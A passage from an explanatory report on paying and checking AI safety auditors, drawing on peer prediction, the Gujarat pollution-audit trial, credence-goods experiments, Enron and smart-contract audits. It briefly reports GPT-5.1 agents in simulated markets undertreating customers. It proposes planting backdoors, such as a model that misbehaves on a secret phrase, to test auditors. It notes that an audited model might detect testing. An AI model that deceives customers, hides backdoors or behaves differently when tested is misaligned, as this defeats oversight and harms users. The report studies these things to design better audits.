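Newer versions of peer prediction compare reports across many assessments and subtract the agreement expected by chance. Auditors who always write "safe" then earn nothing. But *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that people can still coordinate on something irrelevant that is easy to see. In its main example, students who grade one another's essays can use the length or the number of grammatical mistakes instead of reading the essays, and their grades will agree.

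AI auditors could likewise base their opinions on the developer's name instead of testing the system. Suppose half of all systems are dangerous, half come from well-known companies, and dangerous systems are equally common among well-known and lesser-known companies. Two honest auditors whose tests are right 75% of the time agree in 62.5% of cases, which is 12.5 percentage points more than chance. Two auditors who pass every system from a well-known company and fail the rest always agree, which is 50 points more than chance. If pay is proportional to agreement above chance, they earn four times as much as the honest auditors and save the cost of testing.

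Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that no general-purpose scheme that relies only on participants' reports can rule out reports based on a glance at the cover instead of careful work. The organiser can see that the reports follow a pattern but cannot tell which of the two produced it. In experiments they review, participants sometimes reported truthfully, but those in one study settled on reports that carried no information.

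Peer prediction may also penalize an honest auditor for being better than the others. If one team invents a test that reveals a danger nobody else can see, it should expect the other auditors to write "safe". Its pay depends on how well its report predicts theirs, so reporting the danger could lower its pay. The scheme would discourage the discoveries that the public most needs from auditors.

Researchers have started to use peer prediction on AI models themselves. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses it to evaluate and train language models without a stronger model as judge. Its theorems cover the case where one participant deceives alone, and the paper leaves collusion mostly to later research.

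### Occasional checks against the truth

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend a simpler rule. With some probability, someone the organiser trusts assesses the same object as the participant, whose pay then depends on how well the two reports match. Otherwise the participant gets a fixed amount. If testing costs an auditor 1 and raises its expected pay by 4 when a check takes place, the auditor will test if the chance of a check exceeds one in four. This is the same condition as in the extension above, with the probability of a check in place of q.

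The rule works on each auditor separately, so it does not matter what the others do. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that adding peer prediction for the cases nobody checks does not reduce the number of checks needed to make honesty the most attractive outcome for everyone, and can increase it. Their proof covers every general-purpose peer prediction scheme they know of. Once a group has settled on writing "safe", peer prediction rewards each member for writing the same, and the checks have to outweigh that reward as well as the cost of testing.

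Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, defend peer prediction against this result. They study workers who label data for AI systems and can choose any level of effort, whereas Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown's students either do the work or don't. In simulations they cite, peer prediction responded to changes in effort about as well as checks on 20% of tasks, provided the workers were already trying reasonably hard. But their model assumes that workers honestly report whatever they observe, which leaves out collusion. Labellers also complete many small tasks, so there are plenty of reports to compare, while two AI auditors might share only a handful of clients.

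Occasional checks by a trusted assessor therefore suit AI audits better. The assessor's random errors only make the comparison less precise, but if the assessor relies on the same mistaken test as the auditors, the auditors have a reason to repeat the mistake. A government team with full access to the system could check measurements such as test scores, though it could less easily check judgements about how likely a catastrophe is.

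### Giving the auditor a stake

An audit opinion may not need checking if the auditor loses money when it is wrong. *Auditing and property rights* (Iossa and Legros, 2004) assumes that nobody can see how hard an auditor works and that the auditor has no evidence to show for the work. Its examples are publicly owned assets, such as forests and electricity networks, that one firm manages for a time. The government wants to know the asset's condition so that it can reward the firm for looking after it.

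Payment alone cannot motivate an auditor to investigate when the audit opinion cannot be verified. If the auditor is paid more for one report than another, they will send the better-paid report whatever the truth is. Paying the same for every report removes the reason to lie but gives the auditor no reason to investigate. Iossa and Legros show that the auditor makes an effort only if a favourable report comes with the right to buy the audited asset at a price fixed in advance.

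Suppose a forest is equally likely to be worth 100 or 20, and the auditor may buy it for 60. An auditor who has not inspected it expects it to be worth 60 and gains nothing on average by buying. One who has inspected it buys only if it is worth 100, gaining 40 half the time, so inspecting is worth 20 on average. The government can also infer from a purchase that the forest is in good condition, and part of the price can go to the firm that kept it so. In Argentina, firms could bid every ten years for control of electricity concessions, and a winning outsider paid the previous holder.

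An AI auditor can hardly buy a frontier developer, and owning shares in one would reward the auditor for the developer's profits rather than its safety. Iossa and Legros assume that an asset worth more to its owner is also better for the public. That may be true of a healthy forest, but a dangerous AI system can be very profitable.

Requiring auditors to insure the systems they pass would come closer to paying them for quality. Suppose an auditor receives a premium of 10 for each system passed, and pays nothing in claims on safe systems but 50 on average on dangerous ones. If one system in five is dangerous, an auditor who passes everything breaks even. An auditor who can tell the systems apart passes only the safe ones and earns an average of 8 per system audited, so testing is worthwhile if it costs less than 8 per system.

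This incentive weakens when danger is rare. In general, finding out the truth is worth at most

v(1 − v)D

to the auditor, where v is the probability that the system is safe and D is the difference in what safe and dangerous systems cost the insurer. If one system in a hundred is dangerous, the value of testing falls from 8 to about 0.5. It also falls if the auditor cannot pay for the harm. An auditor who would go bankrupt after paying a tenth of the damage cares about only a tenth of it, and in the first case testing would be worth at most 0.8. Catastrophes are both rare and too expensive for an audit firm to cover, so a stake would probably work best for frequent, moderate harms.

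Iossa and Legros also find that the government may do better not to ask the firm that manages the asset about its condition, even though the firm knows it. If the firm's report reveals a bad asset before the sale, an auditor who has not inspected it can safely claim that the asset is good, because the claim no longer risks a bad purchase. For AI, this suggests making auditors commit to an opinion before they see the developer's conclusion about safety, though they would still need the developer's data.

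### Who inspects the auditor's judgement

Whoever checks auditors also needs a reason to do the work. American accounting firms used to review one another's audits. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a public inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, took over much of this work. *Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) compares peer review with public inspection in a model of financial audits.

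In the model, half the projects that seek investment are bad. The auditor passes every good project and catches some of the bad ones, depending on its effort. A checker acting for investors can re-examine clean opinions, and the auditor pays a penalty if the check exposes a failure. Peer reviewers are experts, so they may have a good idea of whether a particular audit went wrong, but they decide how hard to look only after the opinion is out. Public inspectors lack that knowledge, but they can commit to a level of checking before the audit begins.

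Committing in advance to re-examine audits is valuable because re-examination often looks pointless once an opinion has been issued. Most clean opinions are correct, and a reviewer who knows this will put little effort into checking one. Auditors anticipate the weak checking and work less. A prior commitment prevents the reviewer from cutting back on checks.

The results depend on two ratios: investors' loss from a bad project divided by the cost of checking, and the auditor's penalty divided by the cost of effort. If both ratios are 0.8, the equations give these figures.

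| Checker | Bad projects that the auditor catches | Missed ones that the checker then catches | Audits that end in an undetected failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer with no inside knowledge | 15% | 37% | 27% |
| Inspector who commits in advance | 19% | 48% | 21% |
| Reviewer who always knows the truth | 32% | 80% | 7% |

Gao, Lu and Yang prove that investors prefer peer review only if the reviewer is well enough informed. In an example where the reviewer knows the truth in some cases and nothing in the others, investors prefer peer review once the reviewer knows the truth in more than about 5% of cases, because less money is wasted on checking good audits. But peer review leaves fewer failures undetected only once that share exceeds about 27%. Between 5% and 27%, investors save money but more bad projects get through. With AI audits, members of the public who would suffer from a failure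 but don't pay for the checks would presumably want reviewers to meet the higher threshold.

Committing to checks in advance is more attractive when they are expensive, because a reviewer who can decide later will be more reluctant to carry them out. That probably favours inspection for AI, where a repeat audit may take weeks of scarce experts' time. The model also leaves out favours between reviewers, a weakness that Gao, Lu and Yang acknowledge. Such favours are a risk in a field with few auditors, where someone who reviews another auditor's work one year may have their own work reviewed the next.

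In the model, inspection either reveals the truth or finds nothing. An AI inspector could give a wrong answer, because it may share the auditor's blind spots. It would also need the auditor's logs and the preserved version of the audited AI system, which any repeat test requires.

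## Experiments that changed how auditors are paid and checked

The payment rules in the last section come from models and simulations. The best field evidence that such rules can work comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that changed how auditors were hired, paid and checked, and then measured how often their reports were false.

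### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly audit. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sends the readings to the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm that filed false reports.

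The plants chose and paid their own auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. The regulator thought the reports were too unreliable to act on.

The trial ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones.

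Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings, in visits that Duflo and colleagues call back-checks. The staff came unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.

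In the second year, the fund also paid auditors for accuracy. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000. The researchers scored each auditor by taking the difference between the auditor's reading and the back-check for each pollutant, adjusting it for how much such readings normally vary, and averaging the results. Overstatements and understatements could cancel out in this average, so the score measured bias more than precision. Auditors could earn the bonus without catching anyone, as with the vigilant incentives in the last section.

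### How much the auditors lied

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, with 73% between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. A made-up reading just inside the limit cost nothing to produce and was unlikely to attract attention.

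Under the old rules, 56% of back-check readings across all pollutants met the legal limit, and the auditors' figure was 29 percentage points higher. The new rules cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit, so some false reporting remained.

Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new rules, so they clearly knew how to measure pollution. The problem in Gujarat was that auditors did not try or did not report what they found. The trial therefore provides little evidence about auditors who lack the skill to find out.

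About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the drop was in wastewater pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. Because the plants that cleaned up were mostly those far above the legal limit, the share of readings within the limit rose by only 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

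Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where readings were less than 1.5 times the limit. AI audits might likewise become more honest without making any system safer if nobody is willing to penalise developers for bad results.

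The size of the effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. According to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the trial, Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking of audits in January 2015. Duflo and colleagues warn that a permanent scheme could still do worse than a two-year trial, for instance if the back-checkers started to collude with the auditors.

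### Which part of the package worked?

Plants under the new rules got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test them separately, and they doubt that some would work alone. Without back-checks, auditors could keep a higher fee or return part of it to the client. Auditors known for leniency would still win clients if assignment were not random, whatever the back-checks found.

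The bonus started a year after the other changes, which gives some evidence about its effect. Auditors under the new rules reported more pollution than the others from the beginning, so the other changes seem to have had an effect before the bonus. The difference between the two groups shrank during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began.

The jump suggests that paying for accuracy helped, but it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. The bonus started at the same time for all auditors under the new rules, so anything else that changed then could also explain the jump. At least two other things changed. The researchers used the first year's readings to show each auditor how the accuracy formula worked, which told auditors that someone was tracking their accuracy. The number of audit firms working under the new rules also rose, from 18 in the first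 year to 27 in the second.

It is also unclear why the difference shrank during the first year. Duflo and colleagues think the plants were cleaning up. Auditors may also have noticed that nothing happened to those who failed a back-check, and returned to their old practices. The reported readings alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

### A pollution reading can be taken again

Pollution is unusually well suited to back-checks because the auditor and the back-checker use the same equipment and procedures, and each produces a number that the regulator can compare with a legal limit. A second team can rerun an AI model's tests in much the same way.

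The main limit on applying the Gujarat results to AI is that a second auditor often cannot verify a judgement about a model. The second auditor can only offer another judgement, and a bonus for matching it would reward the first auditor for guessing what the second thinks.

Even the measurable parts of an AI audit would be harder to check than pollution readings. Gujarat's auditors filed more than 13,000 readings during the trial, so chance differences between audits and back-checks largely averaged out. AI auditors do far fewer audits. If an auditor completes five a year and each has a 20% chance of a back-check, there is a 33% chance that none will be back-checked that year.

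Surprise may also be less useful in AI audits. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could clean up for the day, and unannounced back-checks made that harder. An AI developer may not know that a back-check is under way, but the model might still detect the test.

Random assignment would need some adjustment too. Duflo and colleagues suggest keeping the same assigned auditor for longer than a year where learning about the client is expensive, as in financial auditing. An AI auditor who has to learn a developer's internal systems would probably need a longer assignment as well.

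### Laboratory markets for expert services

Laboratory experiments can separately test features that the Gujarat trial had to combine. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter tested the theory of credence goods on 936 participants. They ran 16 versions of a market for expert services, switching four features on and off.

In each round, a customer has a big problem or a small one, and only the seller can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and fixes only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and fixes both. A customer whose problem is fixed gains 10, minus the price. Sellers can cheat by giving the cheap treatment to someone who needs the expensive one (undertreatment), giving the expensive treatment to someone who doesn't need it (overtreatment), or billing for the expensive treatment after providing the cheap one (overcharging). An AI auditor would be undertreating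 if it ran a quick set of tests on a system that needed months of work, and overcharging if it also billed for those months.

The four features were as follows:

- Liability: the seller has to fix the problem.
- Verifiability: the seller has to bill for the treatment actually given.
- Reputation: customers can recognise sellers who treated them before.
- Competition: customers can choose between sellers.

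The theory predicted that either liability or verifiability alone would make the market efficient. In the experiment, liability made a large difference, but verifiability made at most a small one. Reputation had little effect on efficiency. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but it did not make the market more efficient unless sellers were liable, because sellers without liability kept undertreating their customers.

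*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) reports some of the detailed results for the versions with competition and without liability. Efficiency in the table is the share of the possible gains from trade that buyers and sellers achieved.

| Other features present | Undertreatment | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 13% |
| Reputation | 64% | 14% |
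| Verifiability | 53% | 34% |
| Reputation and verifiability | 36% | 46% |

Verifiability looks fairly useful here, and Erlei and Meub say it strongly improved efficiency. Dulleck and Kerschbamer judged it less favourably, but they also considered the versions without competition. Even in the table, the market with verifiability falls far short of the full efficiency that theory predicted.

Reputation did little for efficiency, even though customers learned at once whether their problem was solved. Most readers of an AI audit will learn less than that. But two features of the experiment limited the effect of reputation. Customers knew only how a seller had treated them, and the market closed after 16 rounds, when a good reputation no longer had any value. Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe an earlier experiment by Huck, Lünser and Tyran that used a simpler market, in which buyers could see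 the quality of what they had bought. Reputation improved efficiency there, and it did not matter whether buyers knew only their own experience or every seller's whole record. This suggests that publishing more of an auditor's past opinions won't help much if readers still can't judge the quality of each one.

The liability result is harder to apply to AI audits. The experiment imposed liability by making it impossible for sellers to undertreat customers, and no court can guarantee that. The sellers also always knew what the customer needed, so this experiment, like the Gujarat trial, tests honesty and effort more than skill.

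### Reporters who want to look well informed

Meloso and colleagues studied people who did not know how good their own information was. Their experiment had 94 participants and used balls with a coloured core, which stood for the truth, hidden inside a coloured shell. A reporter saw the shell and reported its colour to an evaluator. Each ball came from one of two equally likely urns, and neither person knew which. In one urn, the shell always matched the core, while in the other it gave no information about the core.

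The evaluator then saw the core and estimated the probability that the reporter's ball had come from the informative urn. The higher the estimate, the more the reporter earned. Reporters who saw a blue shell had to report blue, but those who saw an orange shell could also report blue. In an audit, blue could stand for "safe" and orange for "dangerous".

In some rounds 60% of the cores were blue, and in others 80%. In the 60% rounds, an orange shell means the core is probably orange, and honest reporting can be an equilibrium. In the 80% rounds, a core with an orange shell is still 57% likely to be blue, so theory predicts that reporters will always say blue, because they lean towards what everyone already believes.

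Once they had some experience, reporters told the truth 49% of the time in the 60% rounds and 37% in the 80% rounds. The theory predicted a switch from full honesty to none, so the change was in the predicted direction but much smaller. About 41% of reporters mostly misreported in both kinds of round, 30% were mostly truthful in both, and only 15% switched as predicted. Meloso and colleagues think some people dislike lying even when it pays, and this is presumably true of some auditors.

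The evaluators also departed from the theory. Reporters called orange shells blue more often in the 80% rounds, so a wrong blue report was weaker evidence of bad information, and evaluators should have been more forgiving. Instead, they gave reporters who wrongly said blue an average 30% chance of being well informed, compared with 35% in the 60% rounds. This harshness made misreporting less attractive, though reporters still gained from it.

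When Meloso and colleagues replaced the human evaluators with computers that treated every report as truthful, reporters in the 60% rounds learned to be truthful. A trusting audience can therefore encourage honesty, at least if the truth is always revealed later and the answer is uncertain enough beforehand. In Bocconi University's *Why Pundits Can Be Unreliable*, Salvatore Nunnari, one of the experimenters, advises evaluators to judge experts by how accurate they later turn out to be.

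### Markets made of language-model agents

Erlei and Meub repeated the credence goods experiment with AI agents instead of people. Copies of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, played four experts and four customers in each market. Some experts had no assigned goal, while others were told to maximise their own income, to care about fairness, or to maximise the combined income of expert and customer. The markets with reputation ran for 16 rounds, and Erlei and Meub simulated each version 15 times.

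Without verifiability, the effect of reputation depended on the experts' instructions. When experts were told to maximise their own income, letting customers recognise them cut the market's total income from about $15 a round to less than $10, and customers' income over the 16 rounds fell from $160 to $55. When experts had no stated goal, reputation raised total income over the 16 rounds from $234 to $322 and reduced undertreatment from nearly 100% to 87%. When their goal was fairness, experts gave more unnecessary expensive treatments if customers could recognise them.

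Reputation did little to restrain dishonest experts because customers looked mostly at prices. Customers kept buying from cheap experts even when they lost money by doing so. Experts with any customers served about three each on average, twice as many as in the human experiment.

These results are evidence about how such agents behave, not predictions about human auditors. All eight participants in a market were the same model, so the 15 runs don't sample different people with different consciences. The agents also had no careers to protect or legal penalties to fear. One sentence in the instructions cut undertreatment from nearly every case to almost none. Newer models, or the same model with different instructions, might behave differently.

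Erlei and Meub found large differences between agents and people in prices, honesty and the effect of reputation. The efficiency figures for people and agents are not directly comparable, because a seller without customers earned 1.6 per round in the human experiment and nothing in the simulation. The simulations would become directly relevant to AI audits if companies started using agents to choose auditors or do part of the audit work.

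### Testing AI auditors with planted faults

Nobody knows the right answer for a real AI system, so researchers running an experiment on AI auditors would have to work around this, which they could do by planting faults themselves. They might train a model to misbehave whenever it sees a secret phrase, weaken one of its safeguards, or give the auditor a company record that describes a safety test nobody ran. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012) that proposes a similar method, a contract in which an employer secretly changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports it. They used back-checks instead, because pollution varies enough by itself.

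Some systems should have no planted fault. Otherwise, an auditor who called every system dangerous would get a perfect score. A separate team should also try to find each fault beforehand, with the same access and number of days as the auditors. If that team can find the fault, a skilled auditor has a fair chance of finding it too. Faults the team can't find are also useful for testing which auditors admit that they don't know.

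The experimenters would then randomly vary how auditors are hired and checked. In half of the audits, someone playing the developer could choose the auditor and decide whether to offer another contract. In the other half, the experimenters would assign an auditor at random. They could back-check half of the audits in each group. Unlike the Gujarat trial, this design would show the effect of each change separately and whether the two work better together.

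If each auditor worked under several arrangements, the experiment could also help distinguish lack of skill from lack of honesty. An auditor who reports a certain kind of fault when assigned at random, but regularly misses it when chosen by the client, can probably find the fault but lacks the incentive to report it. One who misses it under every arrangement may be unable to find it. Auditors could also give the experimenters a sealed list of findings before talking to the client, and comparing that list with the final report would show what they left out.

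Scoring has to be blind, so the scorers should not know who wrote a report or how that auditor was paid. They should have the list of planted faults and a scoring rule written in advance. The rule needs to be strict about vague warnings. For example, if the planted fault is a secret phrase that switches off the safeguards, a report that mentions only "some concerns about robustness" should not count as finding it.

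Such an experiment could be expensive. Suppose auditors wrongly clear 30% of faulty systems when the client chooses them, and 10% when they are chosen at random. The experiment would need about 60 audits of faulty systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual standard of significance. Brundage and colleagues guess that the most basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, so 120 audits would cost $36 million to $72 million, not counting audits of systems without faults. A first experiment would therefore probably use smaller tasks that take a few days each.

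Auditors who know they are in an experiment will probably also work harder than usual, especially if half of the systems have faults. Mixing a few planted systems into their ordinary work would be more realistic, provided the auditors had agreed to this in advance and the client didn't reveal which systems were planted. But planted faults can test only whether auditors find and report specific problems. Experimenters can't build a model with a known 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, so they would have no correct answer to compare with an auditor's estimate.

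## What happened to auditors' reputations in other markets

Events sometimes show how reliable an auditor is, much as a planted fault does in an experiment. A company may collapse soon after its auditor approved the accounts, or thieves may empty a financial program that an auditor had checked. Researchers can then measure how investors and clients react to what they learn about the auditor. Such evidence comes from financial audits, reviews of blockchain code, credit ratings and many kinds of voluntary certificates, and none of it concerns AI.

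### Arthur Andersen after Enron

Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world when its client Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001. On January 10, 2002, Andersen announced that it had shredded documents about the Enron audit. Prosecutors indicted the firm for obstruction of justice on March 14, a jury convicted it in June, and it stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm was left.

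Companies normally keep an auditor for years, so it is hard to tell from their behaviour what they currently think of it. Andersen's collapse forced all its clients to choose a new auditor at about the same time. *Reputation effects in the market of certifiers* (2014) uses this natural experiment to estimate how bad news about an auditor's quality affects demand. Auditors with worse quality signals lost business. The study concludes that reputation has some effect even when the audited company pays the auditor, which is evidence against the fear that companies mostly want a dishonest auditor.

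That fear was probably at its weakest in 2002, though. Investors were watching auditors more closely than usual, and a company that picked a tainted firm would have had to explain the choice. A company may also have avoided such a firm simply because it did not want to lose a second auditor in two years.

If investors value a trustworthy audit, shares in Andersen's other clients should have fallen when its reputation did. *Vanderbilt study ties public perception of auditor reputation to companies' market value* (Vanderbilt University, 2002) describes a study of the 284 Andersen clients in the S&P 1500, an index of American public companies. These clients lost 2% of their value in the three days after the shredding announcement, and clients of the Houston office that had audited Enron lost 4%.

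The Houston figure may reflect a fall in oil prices rather than investors singling out the office that failed, because Houston is an oil town. Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, note that oil prices fell sharply at the same time and that Andersen's clients were in different industries from those of its four large rivals. They find that these two facts together explain why Andersen's clients did worse than its rivals' clients, and why the Houston clients did worse than the rest. Two other Enron-related events also gave little support for a reputation effect.

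*Information uncertainty and auditor reputation* compares companies by how hard they are to value. Shares in the harder-to-value companies fell more on both the shredding date and the indictment date, as expected if investors rely more on the auditor when they can't judge a company themselves. The same pattern appeared among clients of the other large auditors. Investors may have lost some faith in auditing generally, or they may just have sold their riskiest shares in a bad week.

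Krishnamurthy, Zhou and Zhou (2006), in *Auditor Reputation, Auditor Independence, and the Stock-Market Impact of Andersen's Indictment*, find that the shares of Andersen's clients fell in response to the indictment. By March, however, investors had reasons to sell that were unrelated to the accuracy of Andersen's audits. An indicted firm might lose the right to audit, and its clients would then have to pay a new auditor to learn their business from scratch. Shareholders also value the right to sue an auditor that misses a fraud, and that right is worth little if the auditor is bankrupt. If a company is worth $1 billion and has a 2% chance of a fraud for which its auditor would owe shareholders $200 million, the right to sue is worth $4 million, or 0.4% of the company's value. Losing that right would account for a fifth of a 2% fall in the share price, even if everyone still believed the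 audits.

Arthur Andersen collapsed after a public failure, but a criminal case caused much of the damage, so its collapse is poor evidence of how much harm the loss of reputation alone would have done.

Such failures are also uncommon. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, find that serious errors in the published accounts of American public companies have been rare since 2007 relative to the 5% rate that auditors commonly treat as tolerable. Of the 20 audit committee members they interviewed, 19 called audit quality strong. The committee members may well be right, but researchers count an error only when a company corrects its accounts, so a low rate could also mean that some errors stay hidden. Either way, most auditors go years without a result that could distinguish them from their rivals.

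Inspections examine an auditor's work directly, so they can inform clients about its quality without a scandal or bankruptcy. Erinc Mert and Angela Pettinicchio studied how clients respond to inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American audit inspector, and found that companies preferred auditors that did better in them.

### Reviewers of blockchain code

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, that moves money automatically when certain conditions occur. Developers use these programs to build lending platforms, exchanges and insurance schemes, known as protocols, which together make up decentralised finance. Nobody can reverse a payment once the program has made it, so users rarely recover stolen money. Many developers therefore pay an outside firm to look for faults in the code before launch.

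The market for smart contract audits is probably the closest existing comparison for AI audits. It grew from a handful of auditors in 2020 to over a hundred by August 2025, according to *Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2025). The audits are voluntary, and the client typically pays a fixed fee. Auditors need no licence and share no standard, and most users can't judge the code for themselves. Many firms print disclaimers in their reports, according to CUHK Business School in Hong Kong, and none guarantees that a protocol is safe. In 2023 CertiK, a large auditor, introduced a plan to compensate clients up to $2 million for thefts after its audits, but the average theft in Landsman and colleagues' data exceeds $20 million.

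The two markets differ most in what happens after the audit. Thieves test a protocol almost at once because they can get rich by finding a fault, and nearly 80% of thefts in Landsman and colleagues' data occurred within six months of launch. The theft shows up on a public ledger. The code is usually public too, so a skilled reader can often find the faulty lines and check whether the auditor's report covered them. The reader can then tell whether the opinion was wrong and roughly judge whether a competent auditor would have noticed the fault. An AI model has no faulty line to find, and a criminal who discovers that a model can help with an attack has strong reason to keep it secret.

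Even so, users don't always learn which auditor was responsible. Blockworks, a digital-asset news site, reported that thieves had robbed a project called Team Finance through a function its auditors had checked. The project called the audit firm "reputable" but declined to name it.

In *The Role of Auditor Reputation in an Emerging Audit Marketplace* (2025), Knechel, Maex and Park examine whether a theft from one protocol hurts the auditor's other clients. They started with 267 breaches between January 2020 and June 2022 and kept 28, dropping the small ones and those without adequate data. Most of the excluded breaches were at protocols that two industry databases did not cover, so the results concern the better-known part of the market. For each breach, they measured how much money users had deposited in various protocols the day before and a week later.

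The robbed protocols lost between 23% and 35% of their deposits, depending on the method. Other protocols that the same auditor had recently reviewed lost 4% to 9%, and did worse by roughly 3 to 6 percentage points than clients of auditors unconnected to the breach. Users seem to have blamed the auditor and moved their money. But developers in this field often copy one another's code. If protocols that share an auditor also tend to share code, users may have left because they feared the same fault, rather than because they distrusted the auditor.

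Knechel and colleagues also looked at the tokens that many protocols issue, which trade somewhat like shares. The price of the robbed protocols' tokens fell by about 20%, while the price of tokens from the auditor's other clients fell by only 1% or 2%, too little to distinguish from chance. The penalty therefore appears in deposits, which users can withdraw in minutes, but not clearly in prices.

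In the same tests, a protocol's token was worth about 30% more in the three months after an audit by a firm that people often mentioned on Twitter, but only about 4% more after an audit by a firm they seldom mentioned. Knechel and colleagues also used report length as a sign of quality, and found a rise of about 29% after long reports and about 11% after short ones. They conclude that publicity and good work reinforce each other. Users may instead have rewarded what they could see. An unskilled auditor can write long reports and hire someone to run its Twitter account, so neither signal would distinguish skilled auditors from unskilled ones for long.

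### How long the penalty lasted

Landsman and colleagues follow the auditors' market shares instead. Their data cover nearly 10,000 audit reports, more than 4,000 protocols launched between January 2020 and January 2025, and over 300 breaches. When thieves robbed a protocol that one of the six leading firms had audited, the firm's share of new audits fell by 4.2 percentage points within three months. These firms averaged about 20% of the market each, so the drop was around a fifth of their business. The researchers found no significant loss after six or twelve months.

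Six firms are too few for precise estimates, so the estimates could have missed a lasting penalty. But if the penalty does fade within half a year, an auditor that saves money by skimping can treat the occasional theft as a cost of doing business. The size of the theft made little difference, as a theft twice as large was associated with a further drop of about 0.2 points.

In August 2021 a hacker took about $600 million from PolyNetwork, later returning most of it, and CertiK's market share dropped from roughly 35% to 25%. CertiK published a detailed technical explanation within 48 hours, and its share recovered. PeckShield posted live updates on Twitter and recovered only partly, while Hacken reassured its clients in private and fell from 15–20% of the market to below 5%. Landsman and colleagues read this as a lesson in crisis management. Three firms can't establish that, because CertiK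 might have recovered for many other reasons. If their reading is right, it is rather discouraging, because an auditor can explain a theft well without being good at preventing one.

After a theft, protocols that had used a lesser-known auditor, or none, often hired a leading one. Those that already had a leading auditor were no more likely than others to leave it. The chance that a protocol offered public bounties for faults also rose by 15 to 20 percentage points in the six months after a theft, from a base of about 10%. Bounties make it less important to know which auditor is good, because they pay anyone who can find a fault.

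### Did the better-known auditors do better work?

Reputation is useful to the public only if auditors with good reputations are better. Landsman and colleagues' first comparison suggests they are worse, because audited protocols suffered more thefts than unaudited ones, especially when a leading firm had done the audit. They suspect that developers of risky or complicated protocols are more likely to seek an audit, which could make the comparison misleading.

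Say that thieves rob 20% of risky protocols and 5% of simple ones, that a skilled auditor halves these rates, and that an unskilled one changes nothing. Worried developers go to the skilled auditor, so 80% of its clients are risky. Only 20% of the unskilled auditor's clients are. The rate of theft is then

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2.5% = 8.5%

among the skilled auditor's clients, and

0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%

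among the unskilled one's. Anyone who ranked the two by their records would pick the wrong auditor.

Researchers can compare protocols of similar size and design, but they can't match them on risks that only the developer knows about. Landsman and colleagues therefore look for something that changed developers' choice of auditor without otherwise changing the risk of theft. One candidate is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Development teams with public code repositories could then use ChatGPT to check their own work, and they hired leading auditors much less often. If thefts from these teams rose compared with thefts from other teams, the decline in hiring leading auditors might be the reason.

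The method works only if ChatGPT affected thefts in no other way, which is hard to believe. It may have helped thieves search public code for faults, and the resulting thefts would then be wrongly attributed to the lack of a good auditor. It may also have helped developers remove faults, which would make good auditors look less useful than they are. The size of the estimate is also a reason for doubt, because the equation is linear as written and, read literally, implies that a leading auditor cuts the probability of a theft by 171 percentage points, which is impossible.

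Landsman and colleagues found results in the same direction with several other methods. Across all of them, having an audit is not reliably associated with fewer thefts, but having one from a leading firm is, and so is having a bounty programme. They acknowledge that no study of this kind can fully remove the effect of clients' choices. The evidence makes it plausible that the leading auditors were better, but doesn't show by how much. Because the leading group is defined by market share and visibility, the comparison also can't identify an excellent small firm.

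### Credit ratings before 2008

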